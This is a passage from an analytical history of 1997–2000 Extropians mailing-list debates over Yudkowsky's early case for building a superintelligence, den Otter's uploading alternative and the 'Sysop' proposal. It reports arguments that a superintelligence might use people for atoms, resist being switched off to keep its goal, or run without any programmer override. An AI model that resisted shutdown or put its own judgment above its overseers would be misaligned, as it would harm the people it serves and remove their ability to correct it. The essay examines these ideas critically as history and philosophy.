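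In February 1997, Yudkowsky put the chance that the search would produce an objective, self-justifying goal at between 20% and 70%, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. He thought those odds were good enough. He pointed out that people who sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, don't have to believe that it will work, and that even a 10% chance is enough.

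### Why the possibility that nothing matters drops out

Yudkowsky had a more precise reason for ignoring the chance of failure. One reply in a 1999 thread restated it in terms of expected utility, which makes it easy to write down. Let p be the probability that something has real value, and let V(a) be how good an act a would be in that case. If nothing has value, the act is worth zero. Its expected value is the average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities:

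p · V(a) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · V(a)

Suppose that, if anything has value, building a superintelligence would be worth 10 and doing nothing would be worth 4. Somebody who is 90% sure that value exists expects 9 from building and 3.6 from doing nothing. Somebody who is only 1% sure expects 0.1 and 0.04. Both rank building above doing nothing, as would anyone who thinks the probability that value exists is above zero.

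In the same thread, Yudkowsky presented this to Bostrom as a way to start up an AI that has no goals. The AI considers two propositions, that some goal has a nonzero value and that all goals have a value of zero, and gives the first an unknown probability. If the second is true, all choices are equal, so the unknown probability cancels out. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without having to believe it, and begin by thinking about what that might be.

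Yudkowsky described his essay *Singularity Analysis* (1998) as a series of educated guesses. In it, he gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless. He thought a superintelligence that became certain of this would stop acting, because it would have no reason to do anything. He accepted that this might happen but did not worry about it.

The cancellation is valid for the two cases it covers. A person who suspects that nothing matters loses nothing by acting as though something does. Unlike Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the reward would be infinite, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need an enormous reward to outweigh a tiny probability.

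The formula gives no reason to think that V is higher for building a superintelligence than for doing something else. Yudkowsky had no idea what was valuable, so he had to consider many candidates. If pleasure is what matters, a machine that discovers this and fills the galaxy with pleasure will do a great deal of good. But if it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them, the builders do wrong by switching the machine on, whatever it discovers afterwards. Building it is the best choice only if most of the plausible candidates are like the first.

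The formula also gives no reason to hurry, since a superintelligence built in 2100 could discover the same truth as one built in 2010. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because of nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. A war fought with nanotechnology might sterilise the Earth, and then nobody would find out what mattered. He wanted to finish a seed AI, a program that could redesign itself until it became a superintelligence, by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

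This is a serious argument, because a dead planet is a failure on almost any view of what is valuable. But it depends entirely on a forecast about dates, and 2010 passed without any weapons of the kind Yudkowsky feared. He had allowed for this by presenting his dates as a probable deadline and writing that AI and nanotechnology might both advance more slowly. In the *Plan*, failure meant the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System, while a war that killed billions and left somebody to carry on would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

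### Fabulich's third possibility

In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), Dan Fabulich told the list that the two propositions, "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value", left out the possibility that a goal might have value only to the person who holds it. Yudkowsky's notation gave each goal a single number for its value, but on Fabulich's view a goal has no such number until somebody says whose value they mean.

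This third possibility does not cancel out. If Fabulich's goals matter to him, then some choices are better for him than others, even though none is objectively better. He imagined an AI breaking him down for spare parts. The AI might give this result a positive value and Fabulich a negative one, and both would be correct. He would then be right not to support anybody who wanted to build such an AI.

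Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that objective value exists, and that building a superintelligence would then be worth +10. She gives another 40% to the possibility that nothing has value. The last 20% goes to Fabulich's possibility, that value is relative to human beings, and she thinks that building would then be worth −100, because the machine would have aims of its own and would use people for parts. Not building is worth 0 in every case. The expected value of building is

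0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 4 + 0 − 20 = −16

so she should not build. The case in which nothing matters still drops out, as Yudkowsky said it would. If she ignores it and scales up the other two probabilities, the total changes to about −27, which is still worse than 0. But she can't ignore the human-relative case. With these values, even a 4% chance of it is enough to wipe out the whole benefit of building.

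The result depends heavily on the −100. If the machine would do only a little harm from a human point of view, and she wrote −10 instead, the total for building would be +2. Fabulich had therefore shown that the builders had to ask how the machine would treat people, a question the cancellation had seemed to make unnecessary, but he had not shown that building was wrong.

Yudkowsky might have objected to putting the +10 and the −100 on the same scale, since one measures what really matters and the other only what people happen to want. He had told John Clark in 1997 that he cared nothing for value that varied with the observer. If so, he would replace the −100 with 0, which would bring the total for building to +4. This fits his own attitude but gives Fabulich no reason to share it. People who expect to die in the process have an obvious reason to keep the −100, and Den Otter would soon argue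 on the same list that they should put their own survival first.

Yudkowsky replied a few hours later that Fabulich had read an old version. He said he had since "decoupled" the AI's interim goals from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich was welcome to add "to the AI" after that phrase. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had likewise told Bostrom that he could write an AI without initial goals even if morality was subjective.

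This may rescue the design, but it weakens the case for building it. If an option is most correct only to the AI, nobody else has been given a reason to want the AI to take it. Yudkowsky still seems to have expected something stronger, since he wrote the next day that he would not do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. That kind of agreement would answer Fabulich, but only if all sufficiently intelligent minds reach the same conclusions.

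### What the answer might mean for people

By 1998 Yudkowsky had withdrawn his promise that the Powers would be ethical in any comforting sense. He wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that he had made it without "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant. He had not realised that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for atoms. He still expected a superintelligence to do what was right, but no longer claimed to know that this would be good for people.

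Yudkowsky reduced the matter to three questions. Would a superintelligence still care about efficiency, and so have a use for people's atoms? Would it consider humans valuable? If so, would it upgrade them by force? He then worked out what would happen to humanity under each combination of answers.

| Needs our atoms? | Values humans? | Upgrades us by force? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
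| Yes | No | Does not arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Not stated | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| Not stated | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| Not stated | Yes | No | They live on in a simulated world until they grow up |
| No | No | Does not arise | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or the machines leave them alone with their atoms |

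Yudkowsky filled in such a table even though he had insisted that superintelligent minds would be incomprehensible. He explained that a mind too complicated for anyone to understand might still behave simply as far as people could see, because the basic questions about humanity's fate have yes-or-no answers. Finney made a similar point about posthumans in the debate that September.

The last row is the most surprising, because a machine that cares nothing for people gives them whatever they want. Yudkowsky explained the idea elsewhere in the essay, in a list of reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone. One civilisation in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences treated their makers, and would build its own only if they had treated them well. Superintelligences that want more of their kind to exist would therefore have a motive to give their makers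 a quintillionth of the available computing capacity. He rated this bargain "low probability", and gave "moderate probability" to superintelligences finding a way out of this universe and leaving it to humanity.

Everybody dies only in the first row, but that does not make the chance of extinction one in five. Yudkowsky said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that the arguments changed every month, and that he did not have "the vaguest idea" which answers were right. He did not think he needed to know, because he could use his interim goal to decide what to do in the meantime.

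The first question seems easier to answer than Yudkowsky suggested, at least for the kind of machine he wanted to build. Its interim goal is to find out what is valuable. More computers would help it do that, and it could make them from the matter in people's bodies. It would therefore have a use for people's atoms before it knew whether people mattered. A cautious machine might leave them alone until it knew, since it could not easily undo the damage if they turned out to be valuable. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't guarantee that the machine would reason this way early enough.

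### Why rational goals were supposed to win

Some members of the list hoped to avoid the outcome in the first row by giving the machine the right goals at the start. Yudkowsky thought this would fail. He distinguished rational goals, which a mind adopts because it sees good reasons for them, from arbitrary goals, which someone has given it. He expected rational goals to replace arbitrary ones as a mind became more intelligent.

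Yudkowsky's reason was that a self-improving mind redesigns itself many times. A rational goal can survive this because the mind can always work out the reasons for it again. An arbitrary goal can't be recovered once it is lost, so it has to survive every redesign by luck or force. If such a goal has a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, its chance of surviving 500 of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

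Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which rational goals were certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. Even if no such point existed, he thought it "near-certain" that rational goals would win. His overall confidence that they would win was therefore well above 85%. If "near-certain" means 95%, for example, it was 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.95, or more than 99%.

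This is why he had a low opinion of the alternative, that superintelligences might keep essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that human programmers had given them. Under the heading "Weird motivations", he called this "very slightly plausible", the same rating he gave to a scenario in which machines grind people up for atoms but the victims' immortal souls survive. He also warned that trying to create a superintelligence with such goals would be incredibly dangerous.

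Yudkowsky's main evidence was human behavior. He argued that evolution gave people their desires, and that somewhat more intelligent humans have long replaced evolution's goals with their own. People do this, but it doesn't support his conclusion very well, because they act on other desires that evolution also gave them. A doctor who gives up having children to work in a distant hospital, for example, overrules one strong desire because she has others, such as compassion or ambition. Her example shows that intelligent creatures rearrange the desires they have, but not that reasoning alone could supply a desire to a creature that had none of the relevant kind.

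Yudkowsky also pointed out that human desires are inconsistent with one another. This may well make them unstable, but the cause would then be their inconsistency rather than their arbitrariness. A machine that wanted only to cover the Moon with mirrors would have a goal that was arbitrary but consistent. If it were redesigning itself, it could check that each new version still wanted the mirrors, and it would have reason to, because a version that didn't would not build them. Its chance of losing the goal would not have to stay at 1% per redesign, and might fall towards zero as it became better at redesigning itself.

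### Finding the truth and acting on it

The fourth step of the argument tacitly assumes that there is a moral truth for a superintelligence to find, and that a mind which knows this truth must act on it.

The first assumption is unnecessary, and p can be as small as anyone likes, only if the alternative to moral truth is that nothing matters at all. If value might instead be relative to humans, the possibility Fabulich raised, then the size of p matters. With the values in the example above, a builder should go ahead only if she thinks objective value is more than ten times as likely as human-relative value.

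Yudkowsky had little evidence for an objective value. He knew the obvious objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because statements about what ought to be done follow only from other such statements. He later recalled answering that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to need another real thing as its cause. Because the universe does exist, he reasoned, arguments of this form must be flawed.

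The reply is clever, but people can't see an objective "ought" in the way they can see that the universe exists. Yudkowsky had conceded this in a February 1997 post, where he wrote that he could inspect the universe and conscious experience but had "nothing to point to" in ethics. This was why he spoke of engineering a self-justifying goal rather than discovering one.

In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he had known, he would not have needed superintelligences to tell him. When somebody then complained that nobody could define the term without going in a circle, he suggested "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). He thought that superintelligences would all make the same choices, or would at least all rule out some choices as objectively wrong.

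If this is meant literally, a superintelligence can't do wrong. If it pulled everyone apart for their atoms, that would be right simply because the superintelligence did it. The fourth step of the argument would then be true by definition and would no longer give anyone a reason to build the machine. Yudkowsky presumably meant that superintelligences would agree because they had all noticed the same moral fact. But they might agree for other reasons. For instance, they might all want more matter because it is useful for almost any purpose.

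Philosophers call the second assumption moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Yudkowsky later rejected it. In a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes, he states that "moral internalism is false".

The view has some plausibility when applied to people. If a man says he ought to visit his sick mother but feels no inclination to go, most listeners will wonder whether he means it. But this may only be because people who use moral language generally care about morality. A historian can learn exactly what a dead religion required of its followers without feeling any pull to obey. A superintelligence might know what is right in the same detached way and continue with its mirrors.

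Yudkowsky believed he could avoid the difficulty by giving an AI no initial goals. Without a preset goal such as building mirrors, it would have nothing to distract it from the truth. His FAQ on the meaning of life used the phrase in a modest sense, as a question about which choice is the intelligent one to make. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a much later post by an admirer of the FAQ, quotes its central claim that an AI with a blank slate for a goal system could reason its way to goals with nonzero value.

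A commenter on that post asked why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation, and why learning about some other goal would motivate an AI that already had one to change.

Yudkowsky's 1999 design partly answers the first of these questions. He gave the AI general rules for handling goals, such as the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If some unknown goal might have value, thinking about that goal is worthwhile, so the AI has something to do. But the AI follows these rules, and prefers options with higher expected value, only because a programmer built it to. The programmer would also have to decide what counts as finding the answer, since a machine can't tell that a search is finished without a test. If the test were slightly wrong, the machine would act on the wrong answer with complete conviction.

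### Bostrom's question

In the exchange of February 1999, Bostrom proposed the much simpler precaution of building in respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If there was an objective morality, a superintelligence with full freedom to think about ethics should discover it and change its values accordingly, whatever defaults its makers had given it.

This is an awkward question for Yudkowsky because the precaution ought to do little harm if he was right. The superintelligence would eventually adopt the rational goals anyway, and respect for human rights would either be among them or fade away. If he was wrong, and a superintelligence kept the goals it started with, the precaution might save everyone's life.

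Yudkowsky answered that he could accept Bostrom's proposal as the rational outcome of the debate, but would be much happier if programmers influenced the AI through its knowledge. His objection concerned the period before the AI became a superintelligence. An AI that already knew its programmers wanted people to be happy would probably work out some value for human happiness on its own. If the programmers had also installed that goal by force, the AI would have two versions of it with different priorities, and Yudkowsky feared that even a trivial conflict between them might drive it insane. Programmers also have to protect an installed goal with special code, and that code with more code, whereas they can protect a goal the AI has reached by reasoning by explaining it better.

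The worry has some merit as engineering, because a half-finished mind with two conflicting sets of instructions could behave very badly. But it doesn't justify leaving out every safeguard. An AI that works out its own value for human happiness might arrive at a very small or negative one, and Yudkowsky wrote only that the value would "probably but not necessarily" be positive. By September 2000, he had come to support giving an AI default goals in case life had no meaning, an early sign of a much larger change of mind.

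In 1999, Yudkowsky had no doubt that he would side with the ultimate good if it conflicted with human hopes. His *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors", a phrase that Moravec could have written. In a September 1999 post, *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good. He hoped it would turn out to mean endless growth for every human being.

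### What Yudkowsky later thought was wrong

Yudkowsky returned to the argument nine years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where he attributes it to a character called "Eliezer1997". He warns that he reconstructed it from memory, which he does not trust, and asks readers not to make him look at his old writings because "that's too much pain".

The reconstruction nevertheless matches the older texts quite well. The cancellation appears in *Singularity Analysis* and the exchange with Bostrom, and the supposed link between ethics, consciousness and the First Cause appears in the February 1997 post. The essay also gives the young Yudkowsky a reply to anyone who feared that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. According to this reply, such a person must think either that extermination is right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine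 isn't wrong. This closely resembles what he wrote about spare atoms in 1996. But the essay omits his 1999 claim to have separated the AI's goals from objective morality, so it makes his position look more uniform than it was.

In a companion essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky explains why the conclusion had seemed so natural. His parents had played down the importance of intelligence, and he had reacted by valuing it above almost everything. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to play down intelligence. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. It seemed to follow that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". The chimpanzee example does show that some moral thinking takes intelligence,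 but not that intelligence is enough to make a mind moral.

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also identifies a mistake in the mathematics. When he was younger, he had thought of utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none of it. But the calculation would work equally well if every outcome in the meaningless case had a utility of 100. The expected value of an act would be p · V(a) + (1 − p) · 100, and the second term would still be the same for every act, so it would not affect the ranking. A case drops out of the calculation when all the options in it are equally good, whether or not their utility is zero.

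Yudkowsky would have had to prove that, without objective value, every option is as good as every other. But the options are plainly not equally good to a person who wants to go on living. Fabulich had made the same point in 1999 without using algebra.

A second mistake concerned the word "should", which Yudkowsky had imagined as a force that would move any mind that understood it. He had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever could move every mind must be what people mean by "right". Even if some argument could compel every possible mind to act, it might compel them to do something people would call monstrous. He later warned in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that cognitive power alone would not stop a machine from filling space with tiny smiling faces.

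Yudkowsky criticized himself most for relying on a best guess. He had never rigorously defined "intelligence" or "meaning", partly because earlier thinkers had defined them badly and partly because he had persuaded himself that the case in which he was wrong didn't count. He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and he thought he would have found the flaw in his own if he had examined it as closely. He concluded that vague ideas were acceptable while he was searching for better ones, but that nobody should build a superintelligence on an "interim understanding".

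That standard is severe, and it does not remove the danger that had made him hurry. If somebody else really were about to build weapons that could sterilise the Earth, waiting for a perfect theory could also be fatal. But an approaching war would only be a reason to build a machine that was likely to help, and his argument had never shown that this one would.

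## Den Otter against Yudkowsky: personal survival or a machine successor

Yudkowsky's case for building a superintelligence did not depend on whether people survived it, and den Otter, a reader of the Extropians list, objected to this for a year. On 25 March 1999, in the thread that Fabulich had started, den Otter wrote that he would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became a superintelligence, because any other superintelligence would have him completely at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could upload himself. If objective morality required him to die, den Otter wrote, it could "go and kiss my ass".

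Neither man argued on humanity's behalf. In July 1999 Yudkowsky reminded the list that he had openly declared his first allegiance was not to humanity, and in August he added that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. Den Otter cared mainly about his own survival. He proposed testing uploading on volunteers too clueless to see what it could do for them, and he expected people who were afraid to join his project to "die like the lemmings they are".

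The dispute is useful because Yudkowsky tried to win it on den Otter's terms, arguing that even a thoroughly selfish person should want somebody to build the AI. In March 2000 he told den Otter that the correct action was the same for an egoist, an altruist and a servant of some external good. If that were true, people could disagree completely about the value of human survival and still agree on what to do, because the choice would depend only on the forecast.

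### Why Yudkowsky would not wait

In a message that den Otter quoted in his reply of 25 March, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology would realistically come before 2015 and a self-improving AI in 2020. Later on 25 March, he called how superintelligences would treat people a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Unlike that estimate, the 30% also took into account everything that might go wrong before a superintelligence existed, including war. Since he thought nearly all the hope lay with superintelligence, the two figures imply that he gave humanity at most a 60% chance of surviving until one existed (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

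Yudkowsky's estimate of even odds that a superintelligence would be benevolent reflected ignorance more than calculation. In August 1999 he wrote that on some days he put the probability at 10%, on others at 30% or 70%, and that he might as well split the difference. Even on the 10% days, he believed AI was humanity's best chance.

In January 2000 den Otter wrote that, without hard data, people had to assume a 50% chance of AIs causing human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky answered. He was pleased that den Otter seemed to have become more hopeful, asked what had changed his mind, and explained why an even chance was better than the alternatives. But den Otter still thought the real risk was much greater than 50%, and had used a modest figure to keep the discussion practical. He also pointed out that people might survive without living well, since a superintelligence could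 spare them and then torture them or strand them in a backwater simulation.

Two months later, den Otter summed up Yudkowsky's message to the public as being that AIs might well wipe people out, but that this was fine as long as the AIs found the meaning of life. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying his message was that people would have to face the risk sooner or later, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to wipe them out.

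This is a good argument if waiting does nothing to make the AI safer. In July 1999 Yudkowsky thought the odds of a friendly superintelligence were fixed, whether it started out as a program or as a person. But suppose twenty more years of work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 50%. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the chance of some other catastrophe during those years was below 40%, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By March 2000 Yudkowsky was describing an AI whose conduct might depend on the instructions its programmers gave it. If so, the quality of their work mattered, and he had a reason to take more time over it.

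Yudkowsky's timetable had problems too. In July 1999 he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020 and the first uploads in 2040, with uploading for ordinary people twenty years later. Den Otter noticed that this left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was ample time to destroy civilisation if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky also expected almost everything that nanotechnologists had imagined to arrive within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. In August Den Otter asked why uploading should then take another twenty-five years. He thought it might be ready by 2020, the same year as AI.

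Yudkowsky had based the 2040 date on a paper by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle about analysing the structure of the brain, and den Otter pointed out that Merkle's forecast left out nanotechnology. In July Yudkowsky had also argued that nobody could faithfully turn a person into a superintelligence without help from an existing one, so the first uploaders would be "suicide volunteers". Den Otter had correctly called this an assumption. Neither man's dates were reliable. In October 2001 Yudkowsky still thought the Singularity would most likely come between 2008 and 2010, but it did not happen in those years.

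They also disagreed about which disaster would be worse. Den Otter argued that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and that people might escape runaway nanomachines by going into space or fight them with defensive ones, but a hostile AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that one man in a laboratory could produce a complete nanotechnological arsenal within hours. Rivals would not see it coming, so the balance of power that had restrained the nuclear states would not exist, and this could easily end all multicellular life. He saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal, except that an AI could have a conscience. Den Otter was surely right that an intelligent enemy is harder to escape than a mindless one, but Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that an AI, unlike self-replicating nanomachines, might turn out to be kind.

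### The Sysop

On 12 March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened the argument by proposing a "Sysop Mind", a single superintelligence that would enforce a few rules on all the others (Yudkowsky 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*). A sysop, or system operator, is the person who runs a shared computer.

He started from two possibilities. If every sufficiently advanced mind ends up with the same ultimate goals, nobody could prevent it, and an uploaded human would end up with those goals as surely as an AI. If advanced minds do not converge, programmers should be able to build one with "momentum", which would go on following its first instructions for lack of anything better to do.

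The Sysop's instructions would be to give all humans the chance to upload and grow, and to stop them from harming one another. It would therefore have to stay more intelligent than any of them. It would probably also let them act on the outside world only through an interface it controlled, much as an ordinary program can write to the disk only through the operating system. Harmless requests would go straight through, so Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would feel confined.

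"Who monitors the Sysop?" den Otter asked. He compared the plan to a government giving all its citizens chip implants to correct their behaviour, and guessed that most readers of the list would be outraged. Yudkowsky replied that people distrust such governments because humans have evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record. He argued that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after human women. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the anxiety it caused would do more harm than leaving it out. He said the programmers would just have to get it right the first time, by which he meant building a Sysop that tolerated flaws.

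The analogy with lust covers only one way a machine could go wrong. Den Otter also worried about glitches, which a machine could have without any human vices. Yudkowsky accepted that people could hold him responsible if he misjudged that risk, but this would not have helped anyone killed by a glitch.

Yudkowsky also claimed that if the Sysop did not turn on people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter objected that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years of experience for such a mind, and later wrote that a longer existence gives more opportunities for something to go wrong. Whether this matters depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. If it stays at 1% a year, the Sysop will almost certainly fail within a thousand years. Yudkowsky expected the risk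 to fall quickly because he thought a superintelligence would soon finish all the reasoning relevant to its basic goals and afterwards revise them only in "the sixth decimal place". He had no evidence for this, and den Otter had none for a constant risk.

If there had to be a Sysop, den Otter preferred between three and ten of them. Airliners and the Space Shuttle carry several main computers and obey only commands that a majority of them issue, and he thought an "Assembly of Independent Powers" could provide the same protection. Yudkowsky asked what a designer could do with a group of minds but not with one.

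The usual answer, letting a group outvote a faulty member, helps only when most members are likely to be sound. Suppose three Sysops fail independently and each has a 90% chance of being sound. A majority will be sound about 97% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, which was Yudkowsky's estimate, the figure falls to about 22%, so people would be better off with one. Sysops built by the same team might also share a mistake. An aircraft's computers cannot attack each other when they lose a vote, but den Otter joked that his Powers might begin by trying to assassinate one another.

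One compromise came close to satisfying both men. Yudkowsky had considered an AI that would pause before it was smart enough to discover an objective morality. During the pause, it would upload everybody and give them a couple of thousand subjective millennia of fun, and then it would continue. He doubted the pause would last, because an AI that was unsure whether it was doing the right thing would reason that a slightly better version of itself could be sure, and would keep upgrading. Den Otter compared this to chasing the horizon. He said he would support a temporary Sysop, but only if uploading and escape into space had clearly failed.

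### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

Den Otter proposed that a group pool its money and brainpower and upload all its members at the same moment, so that nobody had a head start. They might then leave in separate space capsules, or share one computer and fight or merge there.

Yudkowsky thought it physically implausible that they could stay in step, and expected one of them to pull ahead and take everything. In 1999 he had already compared a very optimistic 1% chance that den Otter would be among the first six uploaders with a very pessimistic 10% chance that AIs would be benevolent. Den Otter asked who would climb into a machine that killed its passengers nine times out of ten, and said a rational person would look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was offering him worse odds.

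In March 2000, Yudkowsky gave starker figures. If a thousand people upload and only one can win, each has one chance in a thousand. He gave the Sysop at least a 30% chance of working, and everyone would benefit if it did. He asked readers to imagine two boxes with those chances of survival, forget what was inside them, and say "which is more: 0.3 or 0.001".

Let N be the number of uploaders and p the chance that the AI turns out well. An uploader who cares only about staying alive does better with the AI whenever

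p > 1/N

If the AI's chance of success (p) is 30%, the break-even group size (N) is 3.3. Den Otter should upload if he has no more than two partners and back the AI if he has three or more. If p is 10%, the break-even size is ten people. In a group of a thousand, uploading is the better choice only if p is below 0.1%. These calculations assume, in den Otter's favor, that uploading works and is ready in time.

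Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", while the 0.1% followed from symmetry and from there being only one winner. Den Otter said that in that case the AI's true chance might also be below 0.1%. Yudkowsky then defended a range of 10% to 70%. He argued that to go below 10%, somebody would have to be more than 90% sure of a particular obstacle, and that nobody knew enough for that.

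This isn't quite right, because a plan can fail in several ways. Suppose the AI works only if no hostile objective goal exists, its goals stay stable, the programmers choose them well, and they finish before a war. Someone who gives each of these four conditions an even chance, and treats them as independent, claims very little knowledge, yet she gives the whole plan only about a 6% chance. Den Otter still needed a figure sixty times smaller, about 0.1%, to justify joining a thousand uploaders, so the invented 30% was not the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case.

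The weakest part was the 0.1%. It holds only if there can be just one winner. If c is the chance that uploaded minds could live side by side, each uploader's chance of survival is

c + (1 − c)/N

For a thousand people, this reaches 30% when c is just under 30%. In 1999 den Otter thought that the uploads were more likely to compromise than fight, and put the chances of those directly involved at up to 50%. On those figures he was right to prefer uploading. The question was whether superintelligences can share a universe, which no one could settle from the numbers on the two boxes alone.

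### Whether superintelligences would share

In July 1999, Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, had responded to den Otter's argument that a superintelligence would have no rational reason to allow competition. More replied that, by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children grow up to be competitors. He thought a richer and better-educated Africa would contribute hugely to the world's ideas and goods rather than threaten America and Europe. He expected even very powerful minds to gain from exchange, and more uploaded people would mean more partners. He agreed with den Otter on one point. He wrote "I want to *become* something better", and did not want something better to supersede him, as Moravec and, as he understood him, Yudkowsky did.

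Den Otter answered on 1 August that cooperation is for the weak. He argued that a superintelligence that needed help could build more computing modules or create another mind, so its peers would have a value of zero. Because they would also use resources and might have hostile goals, he lowered their value to minus one. Yudkowsky told him he did not dispute the idea of a superintelligence that needed no peers.

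More's economic argument holds for people who can trade but cannot easily rob each other. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. But this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one won't do better by taking what the weaker one owns. America gains from a prosperous Africa partly because conquering it would be expensive and wrong. A superintelligence might find conquest easy, and More had given no reason to think it would consider conquest wrong.

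Den Otter's reply weakened his own plan more than it weakened More's argument. If a rational superintelligence sees every peer as a liability and gets rid of its rivals, then a thousand uploaded extropians will do the same to each other, and most of them will die. That is hard to reconcile with his belief that the uploads would probably compromise. Yudkowsky had raised this problem with him in March 1999, writing that if AI-based superintelligences were hostile, human-based ones almost certainly would be too. He predicted that everybody who wanted to be first would then start sabotaging everybody else, creating a "snake-pit".

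Yudkowsky's remaining argument compared how much a person could gain from each option. In March 2000, he estimated that the AI offered a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, roughly one person's share of the Solar System. Uploading offered a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of getting all 10⁵⁶. He presented these figures in support of the AI, but on average they favor uploading. The AI would yield at most 0.7 × 10⁴⁷ particles on average, while uploading would yield between 10⁴⁷ and 10⁵³.

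Yudkowsky therefore also had to assume that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. Den Otter said that only a superintelligence could know this. But when Yudkowsky asked whether he would rather have a six-billionth of the Solar System for certain or one chance in six billion of having it all, den Otter chose the certain share. He objected that he would be competing with a small elite, not the whole human race, which improves the odds but doesn't change the principle. Someone who chooses the certain share values staying alive far more than owning a second galaxy's worth of matter, so Yudkowsky's comparison of the chances of survival is the relevant one for that person.

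### Whether a machine would be selfish

Den Otter thought he could work out how a superintelligence would behave just from the fact that it had goals. It would have to exist to achieve them, and to keep existing it would need control over its surroundings, which other intelligent beings would reduce. He concluded that it would rank those beings by threat and benefit and deal with them accordingly.

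Yudkowsky answered in July 1999 that selfishness is a complicated human emotion that takes work to build. Altruism, he said, was the "default state of intelligence", by which he meant acting on whatever is right rather than feeling kindly towards others. By March 2000 he was saying that an AI would not have a point of view. He argued that evolution gave people a bias towards themselves because it selected individuals. Nothing had selected an AI in that way, so it was as likely to favour den Otter, or some quark, as itself.

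Yudkowsky also expected that if goals converged, they would converge as factual beliefs do, regardless of each mind's initial opinions. In that case, if he and den Otter were superintelligences and an objective third one decided that they needed killing, both would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky had things backwards, because every goal anybody had ever observed belonged to some observer, and objective morality was the wild speculation. He had earlier given the example of a snake that must eat and a rodent that must escape. Each is right from its own point of view, and no further fact settles which of them ought to live.

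Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point. In August 1999 he showed how den Otter had moved from claiming that survival helps with most goals to claiming that it helps with all of them, then that it is an end in itself, and finally that it is the only rational end. Even the second claim is false, because someone whose goal is to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on the headquarters of its enemies. Den Otter fell back on hedonism, writing that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, so they should live as long as possible to get more of it. But Yudkowsky had already explained that he wanted certain things to happen even if he wasn't there to enjoy them. Parents who buy life insurance similarly want their children to be provided for after they die.

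Having no bias towards itself does not make an AI safe. A machine whose goal is to cover the Moon with mirrors will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because then the mirrors would not get made. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when he wrote that destroying humans because they threatened the manufacture of shoes might be valid logic, but destroying them to protect them would not be. His reassurance therefore applied only to a machine that had the right goal and kept it. Den Otter replied that the Sysop might lose its instructions through a glitch or an unforeseen process, and that wiping out humanity might then serve whatever goal replaced them.

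Later work supports parts of both positions. Bostrom and others developed den Otter's point about survival into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means. The orthogonality thesis also supports den Otter against the belief, which Yudkowsky later gave up, that intelligent minds must end up with the same goals. But the same thesis supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine need not value itself for its own sake. Yudkowsky had already retreated most of the way to this position in March 2000, when he wrote that even if every goal depended on an observer, programmers might still build a Sysop whose goals were not biased towards any particular observer.

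### The threads of October 2000

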